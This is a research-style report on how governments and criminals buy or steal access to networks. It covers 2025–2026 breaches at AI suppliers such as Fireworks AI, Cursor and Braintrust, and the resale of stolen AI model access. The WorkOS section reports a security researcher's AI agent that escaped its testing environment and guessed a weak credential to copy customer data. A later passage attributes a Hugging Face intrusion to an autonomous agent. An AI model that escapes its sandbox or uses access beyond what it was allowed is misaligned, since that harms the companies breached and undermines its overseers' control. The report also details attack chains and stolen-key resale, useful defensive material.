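In March 2025, American prosecutors charged 12 Chinese nationals with hacking. Those charged included two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security and several employees of i-Soon, a company whose internal files had leaked online a year earlier. The charges are allegations, and the United States was still offering rewards for information leading to the arrest of two of the accused.

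Prosecutors say i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's two main security ministries, according to Security Affairs' *The U.S. DoJ charges 12 Chinese nationals for state-linked cyber operations*. TechRepublic's *DoJ Busts Alleged Global Hacking-for-Hire Network* reports that i-Soon charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The FBI (2025) says i-Soon also sold the ministries platforms to do their own hacking.

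By comparison, ZeroFox reports that criminal brokers ask $500 to $5,000 for an ordinary employee's domain account. i-Soon delivered the contents of an inbox that a client wanted, while a broker sells a way into whichever company he happened to break into. i-Soon's higher price suggests that the ministries were willing to pay a lot for someone else to do the whole job.

*Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*, an announcement reposted by the Maryland intelligence centre MCAC, describes hackers who worked both on the ministries' instructions and on their own initiative. One of the accused, Yin Kecheng, wrote to a colleague that he wanted to break into a big target and hoped to earn enough to buy a car, according to a news account quoted in *Silk Typhoon Hackers Indicted* (Schneier, 2025).

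Yin's partner, Zhou Shuai, comes closest to being an access broker whose customers include a government. The U.S. Treasury Department says he has sold stolen data and access to compromised networks since at least 2018. In 2020 he appeared to be working from a list of intelligence requirements, which included telecommunications records, border crossings and information about public servants. The department thinks the list almost certainly came from the Chinese Communist Party's intelligence services. In early 2021, Zhou brokered the sale of documents stolen from an American defence contractor. The pair's victims also included technology companies.

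But the department does not name anyone who bought network access from Zhou. Prosecutors describe customers for the stolen data, and The Record quotes prosecutors as saying that only some of those customers had connections to China's government or military.

A group that Mandiant labels UNC5174 also sold access, but its connection to the state is less certain. *Bringing Access Back* (Raggi, Aprahamian and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group exploited a flaw in F5 BIG-IP, a device that manages network traffic. Another company published details of the flaw on 25 October 2023, and two days later UNC5174 was running commands on a victim's device from an account it had created. Under the name "Uteus", the group then tried to sell access to American defence contractors' devices, British government bodies and institutions in Asia. In February 2024 it claimed to have used a different flaw to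 break into hundreds of organisations. Mandiant confirmed several of these break-ins and thought the rest were probably real.

Uteus claimed on criminal forums to be backed by hackers connected to China's Ministry of State Security. The claim is weak evidence by itself, because a seller might invent a powerful patron to impress buyers. Raggi and colleagues also note that known brokers for the ministry were attacking the same organisations at the same time. They conclude that UNC5174 may be a contractor for the ministry, but they do not identify anyone who bought from it.

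This mixture of state and private work is not new. In 2020, American prosecutors charged two hackers who had allegedly worked with a provincial department of the ministry while also stealing for their own profit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* lists their targets as intellectual property, confidential business information and COVID-19 research. This case is a closer precedent for theft from an AI company than the theft of a dissident's email.

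The most recent example concerns a supply of exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group, probably in the city of Changsha, that used Claude to search security products and network devices for unknown flaws around the clock. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible discoveries in a month. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) attributes this "exploit foundry" to two undergraduates, whereas Anthropic says that two of the group's operators were undergraduates.

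Anthropic calls the operation espionage. The group surveyed foreign governments' networks and gathered public material on subjects that would interest a government, such as American military doctrine. But Anthropic names no government customer, and it found that the group concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims in China. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group may have been working for the state, building a stock of exploits to sell, or practising for a career. A new flaw in a popular firewall would be valuable in any of these cases, because it gives access to every company that uses the product.

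### Who pays whom?

Sorting the cases by payment gives a more modest picture than headlines about governments and criminals joining forces.

| Who supplied the access | Who used it or might have | What is known about payment |
|---|---|---|
| Amadey's operators, criminals | Secret Blizzard, Russia | The group may have paid or may have hijacked the malware |
| Pioneer Kitten, Iran | Ransomware affiliates | The Iranians received a percentage of ransoms |
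| Jumpy Pisces, North Korea | Play's operators | Unknown |
| Earth Estries, China | Earth Naga, China | No sign of payment |
| UNC5174, China | No known buyer | The group offered access for sale |
| i-Soon, Yin and Zhou, China | Chinese ministries and other customers | The ministries paid, mainly for stolen data |

The strongest evidence of payment is for Iranian hackers taking a share of ransoms and Chinese ministries paying contractors. The Iranian state apparently wasn't involved in the hackers' deal, and the Chinese ministries were mostly buying information that had already been stolen. Secret Blizzard's use of Amadey is the only case here in which a spy agency might have paid ordinary criminals for access.

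### What would a government gain?

A spy who receives a working login from someone else can skip the weeks of preparation that usually go into a broker's sale. Earth Naga could skip even more work, because Earth Estries had already spread through the agency's network.

It also gives a government more potential targets, because criminals infect or break into thousands of organisations that no intelligence officer would have thought of attacking. Most are useless to a spy, but someone with a survey program like Secret Blizzard's, or just a list of company names, can pick out the few that matter. A small contractor to an AI developer could be among them.

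Working with criminals can also give governments deniability. AP's *US charges Chinese hackers, government officials in broad cybercrime campaign* reports that the Chinese contracting system is meant to give state security forces cover. Using criminals' malware can have a similar effect, because an administrator who finds Amadey on a laptop may assume that someone wanted to mine cryptocurrency, clean the laptop and never look for a spy. Several of the Ukrainian devices had their Microsoft security software switched off when they were infected, and Microsoft noticed Secret Blizzard's tools on them only weeks or months later.

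Finally, a government that uses someone else's access does not have to reveal its own methods. An unknown software flaw loses its value once defenders notice it, so an agency that has one may prefer to start with a cheap stolen password and save the flaw for a target it cannot reach otherwise.

### What would it risk?

Buying access is risky for a government because sellers lie and some of them work with the police. Albashiti sold to an undercover FBI agent and Dragomir to an informant, and an agent could presumably pose as a seller too. An intelligence officer who asks a broker for access to a particular AI company also reveals which company interests his government, and the broker can sell that information.

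Private contractors are more dependable than anonymous brokers, but using them carries other risks. The leak of i-Soon's files and the American charges identified individual hackers and their customers, and revealed their prices. A contractor who chooses his own targets may also attack one the government would have avoided.

A broker may also sell the same foothold twice, for example by selling a contractor's login to an intelligence service and then to a ransomware affiliate. The intelligence service wants to stay for months, but the affiliate wants to encrypt everything as soon as possible. After the encryption, the victim resets its passwords and calls in investigators, who may find the intelligence service's tools along with the affiliate's. Unit 42 investigators, called in after the Play ransomware attack, found North Korean activity that had begun more than three months earlier.

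After creating its own accounts on the F5 devices, UNC5174 tried to fix the flaw with the manufacturer's script, probably to keep other hackers out. That might reassure a buyer, but it wouldn't stop the seller from selling the same accounts to someone else.

Microsoft thinks borrowed access is less useful against well-defended networks, where defenders can detect and remove several intruders at once. A frontier developer that monitors its systems closely may therefore be a poor target for this approach, though its smaller suppliers may be much easier targets.

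### Why capable states rarely need a broker

A capable intelligence service can usually break into a network without buying access. Brokers sell whatever access they happen to have, while a spy agency often wants to get into one particular company and has the time, staff and tools to keep trying.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian operation of this kind, which the company links to a group named Midnight Blizzard. The hackers wrote their own malware, ran their own phishing platform and broke into at least three companies that manage hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices. They attacked more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. From one they stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied its parts. An AI developer might fear this sort of technical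 theft, and Anthropic does not describe a broker playing any part in it.

Chinese state hackers have shown similar independence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to run its own espionage operation in September 2025.

The largest recent example is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, November 2026). According to Futurism (November 2026), Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool, one of Binance's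 own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. A stolen password may have helped, but a broker could hardly have sold the attackers most of what they needed.

The Binance theft matters for AI companies because it shows how much effort a government's hackers will put into a single well-protected target. Model weights are harder to turn into money than cryptocurrency, so North Korea may be less interested in them. A government that wanted a frontier model for its own use would not need to sell the weights, and could justify months of work at least as easily as North Korea could for cryptocurrency.

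Even capable states sometimes use other people's access. Secret Blizzard has excellent tools of its own and still used Amadey, presumably because it was convenient. Less capable governments have more to gain, since buying access could give them a foothold they would struggle to get themselves.

### Has a government bought access to an AI developer?

As of early December 2026, no public case shows a government buying access to the network of an AI developer or one of its suppliers. Three cases come closest. Yin and Zhou attacked American technology companies, but the Treasury does not identify any of them as an AI developer. The Russian hackers stole a drone's vision software without needing to buy access. Chinese AI companies distilled Claude through fraudulent accounts, not through access to Anthropic's network.

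The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. An intelligence officer could search Russian Market for an AI contractor's web domain and buy an employee's saved passwords for about $10. He wouldn't have to negotiate or explain himself, and the seller would probably take him for another fraudster. Even if the contractor noticed the login, it would have trouble telling whether he had bought the password or stolen it himself. Microsoft couldn't determine whether Secret Blizzard had bought or stolen its access through Amadey, even though the group left its own malware on the devices it reached.

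However, investigators have found state hackers in other hackers' operations several times, in Ukraine, South Asia and South-East Asia. If governments regularly bought their way into AI companies, a careless buyer, an informant or a forum's seized records would probably have exposed one of these purchases by now. But occasional purchases could easily have escaped notice.

Criminals have shown more open interest in frontier models. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to access an unreleased Claude model. He failed. Anthropic describes his motive as financial and doesn't mention any government involvement.

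## Which AI companies and suppliers have criminals broken into?

The extortionist who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days did not get the unreleased Claude model he wanted. Since late 2025, criminals have had more success breaking into less famous firms that run, test, host or measure AI products for other companies, and have mostly taken those companies' secrets and data. Several of these break-ins happened in October and November 2026, and some victims have already corrected their first accounts, so more details may change.

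### Fireworks AI

Intruders broke into Fireworks AI's systems twice in October 2026, by different routes. The company runs open-weight models for companies that would rather not manage AI chips. It has over 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

In the first breach, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, the intruders used the company's internal logins. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) notes that Fireworks has not said how they got them. The intruders read the environment variables of tests that customers were running on models. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and programmers often keep secrets in them. The ones the intruders read included keys and tokens for other services.

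The second breach began on 23 October with a security incident at a cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, an intruder reached those machines through the provider and ran an unauthorised program on them, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks noticed the same day, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's November bulletin. The breach included tens of thousands of files, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Claims Journal.

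In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) reports that investigators traced the first breach to a well-known criminal group that was after money. Fireworks connects the group with LLMjacking but has not said who was responsible for the second breach. It is also not public whether the group stole the first logins itself or got them from someone else.

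Fireworks first told customers it had no evidence that the intruders had accessed their models, datasets or training data. A month later, it reported that the intruders had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights.

Criminals came no closer to stealing a model in any of the other cases. But these weights were probably nothing like a frontier model's. Fireworks specialises in models that anyone can download, so the weights most likely belonged to customers who were adapting one of those models for their own use. "Incomplete" could mean that the training had not finished or that the intruders reached only part of a file.

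The intruders did not get payment card numbers, which Fireworks doesn't store. The company also found no evidence that they had read customers' requests to models or the models' answers.

That last statement seems to conflict with what happened to Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the intruders accessed AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces. Notion had used Fireworks both to run open-weight models and to sort data for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. The transcripts may therefore have been in a stored dataset, which the intruders could copy without accessing live traffic.

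Notion first heard about the incident on 2 November and disconnected its systems from Fireworks. Fireworks didn't tell Notion that the intruders might have accessed customer data until 6 November, a month after the first breach.

Uber learned of the breach sooner but lost more sensitive information. Its attacker used Fireworks' valid logins to read drivers' licence details from cloud storage that Uber had set up for Fireworks. David's timeline dates this to 7 October, the day after Fireworks found the intrusion and began to contain it. Fireworks warned Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. Uber's own alerts never went off. According to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026), state records show at least 7,870 affected people in three states, and Uber also notified other states.

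### How the theft spread to Cursor

The worst consequences were at Cursor, a company that makes an AI-assisted code editor. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a shared storage area containing records of coding sessions, which the two companies used for training models. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) summarises Cursor's investigation, which found that Fireworks had exposed the key and an attacker had obtained it. The attacker then moved from one set of secrets to the next:

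1. The key only allowed its holder to read files, but this was enough to copy the records. Most dated from 2025, and some contained secrets that Cursor had failed to remove.
2. With those secrets, the attacker got into several online services that Cursor used internally, and read archived code, emails, customer support information and usage statistics.
3. This internal data contained another login, which let the attacker change files in the store where Cursor's users download extensions (add-ons for the editor).

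On 29 October, the attacker used this last login to replace the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with a malicious copy. Cursor distributed it for about 11 hours. Up to 5,000 users may have received it, though nobody has confirmed that many infections.

The malicious extension tried to give the attacker a permanent way to log in to each programmer's computer. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that this failed on most machines because the attacker made programming errors and the extension lacked administrator rights. But the extension also sent the attacker information about each machine. Cursor's *Security notice* lists the username, the email address the programmer used for code, and the names of environment variables, though not their contents.

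This is roughly what an attacker would collect before deciding which computers to return to. A work email address often reveals the employer, and the name of an environment variable can reveal that a machine holds a key for a particular AI service. Secret Blizzard's survey program served a similar purpose on computers that criminals had infected with Amadey. There is no evidence that Cursor's attacker planned to sell access to the computers, but a broker could have used the list to start advertising it.

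Cursor says the attacker did not reach its production systems, its customers' code repositories or the official updates to its editor, according to Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026). The attacker copied session records from fewer than 0.05 per cent of the users who had left Privacy Mode off. The attack exposed API keys, which let programs use online services, for fewer than 0.01 per cent of customers. Anthropic told Microsoft that the attack had not compromised Anthropic's systems.

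It is unclear who the attacker was. The group suspected of the first Fireworks breach had a motive, because it makes money from stolen AI access and programmers' computers are a good place to find more. But someone else could have obtained Cursor's key. As David points out, no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion led to the incidents at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

### Braintrust

Braintrust sells software for testing and monitoring AI applications, and its customers store their keys for AI models with it. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that hackers got into one of the company's accounts at Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider. Braintrust discovered the breach on 4 May 2026, after someone reported suspicious behaviour, and emailed its customers the next day.

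The account the hackers entered probably gave them access to customers' AI keys. Braintrust confirmed that the breach had affected one customer, and three others reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI models. Braintrust had found no wider exposure when it published its notice, but it advised all customers to replace their keys. Neither SecurityWeek nor *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports who the hackers were or how they entered the account.

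The security executive Jaime Blasco told SecurityWeek that the keys probably included those of Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Notion and Stripe. This was an outsider's estimate of who stored keys with Braintrust, and it doesn't mean that anyone misused them. More importantly, Blasco said that tools like Braintrust's have become a "credential warehouse". A hacker who breaks into one can find keys that might otherwise require breaking into dozens of companies.

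If thieves caused the spikes, they were running models with the stolen keys within days of the discovery. They could have been the hackers or people who bought the keys from them, and a victim's bill would look the same either way.

### Northflank and Trigger.dev

Northflank, which hosts other companies' applications and databases, told customers on 30 October 2026 to assume that an intruder had decrypted all of their environment variables and to replace every secret. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) adds that customers had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys. Northflank had not said who the intruder was, how they got in or how many customers the breach affected, and there is no evidence of a sale.

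Northflank's engineers looked at the first alert within a minute. They made their first change to the network 19 minutes after the alert arrived and two more over the next hour or so. Northflank still could not tell customers that their secrets were safe, because an intruder with access needs very little time to copy a list of keys.

Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for software developers, reported its own break-in two days later. Allam (2026) writes in a short notice, *Security Disclosure*, that an attacker accessed some customers' environment variables, and that the company blocked the exploit and emailed the owners of the affected accounts. The word "exploit" suggests a software flaw rather than a stolen password. Allam does not identify the attacker, mention a sale, or report that anyone used the customers' AI keys.

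That last detail is easy to overlook because the news coverage presented the Trigger.dev breach as part of a wider wave of thefts. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) covers all three companies and reports that hackers have been collecting AI access tokens. Of the three, only Northflank has customers who are known to have reported misuse of their keys. WorkOS turned out not to have been the victim of a crime.

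### WorkOS

WorkOS sells login and user-management software. On 30 October, it noticed unusually many requests to an internal sales tool, and three days later it began telling customers that someone had copied their data. On 6 November, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) corrected that account, reporting that a security researcher's AI agent had escaped from its testing environment, found the tool on the open internet and guessed a weak credential.

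The agent first got in on 25 October, five days before anyone noticed. It retrieved business contact details, account histories, and summaries of sales calls and support conversations. The breach affected only data from the sales and support systems. The researcher came forward, confirmed deleting all the data, and told WorkOS that nobody else had received it. An independent forensics firm checked the researcher's statements against WorkOS's logs.

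A criminal could easily have done the same thing, so the case does say something about WorkOS's security at the time. But it does not belong in a count of criminal break-ins. (Nor is it safe to count the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, as a break-in by people. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes it to an autonomous AI agent system.)

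### Incidents that touched OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to measure how people used its developer website. Mixpanel said the breach began with a text-message phishing campaign, which it detected on 8 November 2025. The next day, it learned that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset containing information about OpenAI's customers. OpenAI made this public on 26 November in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). It later clarified that the incident had affected API users and a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted support tickets or logged in to the developer website.

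OpenAI told its users that the attacker had obtained no chats, passwords, API keys, payment details or government IDs, and that this was not a breach of its own systems. The dataset might still help a criminal write convincing phishing messages, because it identifies people who use OpenAI's products. OpenAI did not describe a sale in its notices.

In the April 2026 incident involving Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders went further and used the model itself, with help from information stolen from Mercor. One of them was reportedly an Anthropic contractor, so this was partly insider misuse, and the group may not be criminals in the same sense as an extortion crew.

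### The cases side by side

The table treats Fireworks' two breaches separately because the intruders used different routes.

| Victim and date | Way in | What the intruders reached | Did access change hands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Phishing by text message | Data about OpenAI's customers | No evidence |
| A supplier to Anthropic, April 2026 | Leaked information and an insider's help | Use of Claude Mythos Preview | Stolen information reached the group; no known sale |
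| Braintrust, May 2026 | A cloud account | Customers' keys for AI models | Not known |
| Fireworks AI, early October 2026 | Internal logins | Secrets, billing records, datasets, incomplete weights | Not known |
| Fireworks AI, 24 October 2026 | A cloud provider | Development machines and customer data | Not known |
| Cursor, October 2026 | A key that Fireworks held | Internal services and the extension store | Not known |
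| Northflank, October 2026 | Not known | Probably all stored secrets | Not known |
| Trigger.dev, disclosed November 2026 | Probably a software flaw | Some customers' stored secrets | No evidence |
| WorkOS, October 2026 | A weak credential | Sales and support data | No; an AI agent acted by accident |

### Other people's keys

Braintrust, Fireworks, Northflank and Trigger.dev all hold secrets that belong to their customers. A testing tool needs a key to send requests to a model, and a hosting company needs the settings of the programs it runs. Most of these secrets let a thief use a model at someone else's expense or get into another company's online services, and are unrelated to model weights.

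As a result, a break-in can affect companies that have no direct relationship with the victim. On 19 April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites, published a security bulletin about a break-in. AI Stats, one of the services that responded, replaced its internal secrets and advised its customers to replace theirs, although it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its users' data, according to its *Security Notice* (2026).

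Cursor's case shows that a stolen key can also lead to other kinds of access. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes a similar sequence in October. No one had cancelled a leaked master key for LiteLLM, software that connects programs to AI models from different companies. Attackers used the key to steal tokens for GitHub, where programmers store code, and then released a malicious software package that stole more logins. In both cases, attackers started with one exposed key and ended up distributing malware to programmers.

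This is the most worrying pattern for frontier developers. An engineer at an AI company who installs a tampered extension lets the attacker onto a company computer, even if the company has never heard of the supplier whose key started the attack. However, neither account shows this happening at a frontier developer, and most of the computers that received Cursor's bad extension did not allow the attacker to log in.

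Companies' early announcements have also been unreliable. Fireworks first said it had no evidence that intruders had accessed datasets, then found that they had reached some. Cursor initially reported one malicious version of the extension and said it had no evidence of others, then added a second. WorkOS's intruder, at first unidentified, turned out to be an AI agent. Investigations take weeks and customers need a warning sooner, so these companies were not necessarily hiding anything. But a company's statement in the first week that it has "no evidence" of theft is much less reliable than the same statement in the second month.

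### Did anyone sell the access?

None of these cases includes a documented sale of access to a victim's network. There is no known forum listing for Fireworks or Braintrust, and no court record like those for Volkov and Dragomir. But intruders did steal the same kinds of secrets that brokers trade in, and someone used a few of them.

The best reason to suspect a hand-over at Fireworks is Google's finding, cited by Greig, that some LLMjacking groups now concentrate on getting access and pass it on to others, who resell the use of the models. If the group at Fireworks works this way, the people who obtained the logins may not be the people who used them. But Google was describing the trade as a whole, and one group can do both jobs.

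The thieves at Fireworks might also have sold Cursor's key to someone more interested in programmers' computers than in AI models. They could equally have tried the key themselves, as anyone with a batch of stolen keys would. The public timeline fits both possibilities.

The Mercor information is the clearest example of stolen material moving between groups, because hackers took it and a different group used it to find Claude Mythos Preview. But leaked material can spread without anyone paying for it, and this information showed the second group where to look without giving them a working login.

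The lack of a documented hand-over is not very surprising. Mandiant found that one group had taken over another's access in 10 per cent of the intrusions it investigated in 2025. If the same rate applied to the eight incidents in the table that did not involve an AI agent, the chance that none included a hand-over would be about 43 per cent (0.9 to the power of eight). This calculation treats the incidents as independent, which those at Fireworks and Cursor were not. A hand-over could also have gone unrecorded, because the public records omit how the intruders entered in several cases.

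An advertisement on a forum would not settle the question either. In June 2026, someone offered what they described as a large dataset from Notion for sale on X and on Breached Forums. *Security update (July ‘26)* (Pyykonen, 2026) reports that Notion investigated with an outside partner and concluded that the material was fake. Notion clearly benefits from that conclusion, but sellers also clearly benefit from claiming to have a well-known company's data. Investigators could establish a real sale more easily if they could match a listing to a particular login and then show that someone else later used that login.

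### Are suppliers really the usual way in?

Almost every victim in the table is a supplier. Attackers may usually reach AI companies through their suppliers, but the public cases are poor evidence of this because suppliers have more reason than developers to reveal a break-in.

One reason is that American state laws generally require companies to notify people when someone steals certain personal information about them, such as driving licence numbers. Uber therefore had to write to its drivers, and reporters could then ask which company had lost the data. A thief could copy a developer's research notes without taking any personal information, in which case these laws would not apply. The developer might still have to inform a regulator or a business partner, but the public wouldn't necessarily hear about it.

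Suppliers also have a practical reason to disclose break-ins. Braintrust and Northflank could not replace their customers' AI keys, which other companies had issued, so they had to ask the customers to do it. A warning to hundreds or thousands of customers soon becomes public. By contrast, a developer whose own passwords leak can change them without telling anyone.

Differences in disclosure could greatly distort the public record. Suppose that in one year criminals break into 20 suppliers and 20 developers, and that 16 of the suppliers but only four of the developers announce it. The public then knows of 20 break-ins, 80 per cent of them at suppliers, although criminals broke into just as many developers.

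There are also far more suppliers than developers, since only a few companies train frontier models while a great many host, test or monitor AI products or label data for them. So most victims would be suppliers even if each supplier were as well protected as Anthropic or Google. A count of victims can't show that suppliers are easier to break into unless someone also counts the companies that criminals attacked without success.

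Companies' explanations may also slightly exaggerate the role of suppliers. OpenAI stressed that the Mixpanel incident was not a breach of its own systems. Cursor correctly traced its problems to a key that Fireworks had exposed, but Cursor had left secrets in the records it shared. Users of Cursor's editor would reasonably regard Cursor as the supplier that failed them.

There is good support for the claim that criminals often steal an AI company's data from its suppliers, since it happened to OpenAI's customer data at Mixpanel and to Cursor's session records at Fireworks. A separate claim is that criminals often use a supplier to get into an AI company's own systems. The table has two clear examples of this, the Cursor breach and the second breach at Fireworks, where the intruder came through a cloud provider. The intruders who used Claude Mythos Preview stayed in the supplier's environment,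 and the Mixpanel attacker got only what Mixpanel held.

Disclosure bias hides some kinds of attack better than others. An extortionist who copied valuable files from a frontier developer would threaten to publish them, and if the developer refused to pay, he would have a strong incentive to publicize the theft. Many such thefts would probably have come to light by now. A theft might stay secret, though, if the developer paid or if the thief was a spy, who would make no demand.

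## Do criminals trade in AI models, or only in the use of them?

Criminals sell the use of frontier models on a large scale. They have also tried to sell an AI developer's source code, and one group has published what it describes as a drug company's AI models. But there is no public evidence that anyone has sold the weights of a frontier model.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

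Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft involving closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. No such case had come to light by early December 2026 either. Earlier leaks came from people with legitimate access. Someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online in 2023 after Meta had shared them with researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model in early 2024.

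The incomplete weights that intruders reached at Fireworks AI probably did not belong to a frontier model. In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP took more from a leading developer, the French company Mistral. *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the group took 450 repositories of source code and training data and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach, which it linked to a contaminated software development kit (a package of tools for programmers), but said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

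Nothing in that account suggests that TeamPCP took any weights. Mistral gives away the weights of many of its models, so its code and data may have been more valuable secrets than its weights.

Mistral's code was on sale again in September. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that the company denied a second break-in and that the code closely resembled the material from May. Anyone who has a copy of stolen files can advertise them as new, so one theft can look like several.

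### How LLMjackers divide the work

LLMjacking has grown into a business with specialised jobs. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, 2026) describes victims who received cloud bills with hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent charges. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google has started to notice a "division of labor" between groups that obtain access and groups that resell it.

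The groups that obtain access might find a key that a programmer accidentally left in public code, or steal one from a computer infected with an infostealer. They check which models the account can use and look for logins with more privileges. In several of the incidents Google describes, the victim had never turned on its cloud provider's AI services, so the intruders turned them on.

The resellers combine many stolen keys in a gateway, which Google calls an "LLM Mixer". A customer sends a question to the gateway, which forwards it to the AI company with one of the stolen keys and returns the answer. If a victim cancels its key, the reseller can use another. The customer never needs to see a key and may not realise that there is a victim.

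Unlike an access broker's customer, who gets a foothold and can explore the victim's network, a mixer's customer only gets answers from a model. But whoever stole the key may also have a foothold in the victim's cloud account, and could sell that separately.

Bills can grow too quickly for an administrator who checks them once a day to notice in time. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases. In one incident, criminals made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. In a May 2026 case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, a criminal with a long-lasting cloud key sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes (Business Standard, 2026).

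Some thieves also check how much the victim is being charged. One created and deleted a series of short-lived accounts while watching the victim's billing page.

### Why stolen AI access is so cheap

Sugue also describes a reseller that ran up almost $1 million on one company's account while offering customers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. The reseller was apparently Jet Night, which sells an unlimited plan at that price. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google believes Jet Night runs on stolen keys.

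At $60 a month, a reseller would need more than 16,000 monthly payments to collect $1 million. Resellers therefore probably earn much less than their victims lose, but they can still profit because they don't pay for the model.

Other sellers also offer large discounts. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a study by the login-security company Okta, found discounts of 70 to 90 per cent. *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, puts the lowest prices at 3 per cent of the official rate.

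Some of the supply comes from the same infostealers that access brokers rely on. Kirk examined data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, which someone had released on the messaging app Telegram in August 2026. The data contained thousands of working session tokens for large technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys. A session token proves that a user has already logged in, so a thief who copies it can skip the password and the second proof of identity.

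Some cheap offers, though, rely on free credits instead of stolen logins. A service called Poison Claude collected the $100 credits that Amazon Web Services gives new customers and used them to resell Anthropic's models. A configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Another service says it uses credits intended for start-ups. Kirk also counted more than 105,000 automated attempts in one month to sign up for an AI video company's free trial, from only 251 internet addresses. In these cases the AI or cloud company bears the cost, rather than another business.

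Resellers also look for AI servers left open to the internet. The security company Pillar set up trap servers that imitated badly configured AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days from December 2025 to January 2026 (Cohen and Fogel, *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, 2026).

In part of this traffic, Pillar found that computers linked to a website called silver.inc tested open servers two to eight hours after public scanning services listed them, checking which models each server offered and how well they answered. The website then resold access to more than 30 AI providers, advertised on Discord and Telegram, and accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency. Its operator used the name "Hecker".

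The 35,000 figure counts sessions rather than thefts, and many of the sessions had nothing to do with resale. By late January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for connections between AI models and companies' files or databases. Many of the servers Pillar imitated would normally run open-weight models, so a thief who found a real one would gain free computing power but no access to a frontier model.

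Google, Okta and Pillar all sell security products, which gives them a reason to make the problem sound urgent. But they observed it in different ways, through investigations, stolen data and traps, and all found organised resale.

### Who uses it?

Some buyers want a lower price. Others can't legally buy access themselves, because American AI companies don't offer their leading models in China and a few other countries. Anthropic traced one account to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A developer's identity checks do little if a dozen people share one account under a false name.

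Criminals also use stolen access for further crimes. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, who stole AI keys from their targets' software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Kirk points out that using stolen accounts makes attackers harder to trace, because the activity initially leads investigators to the account's owner.

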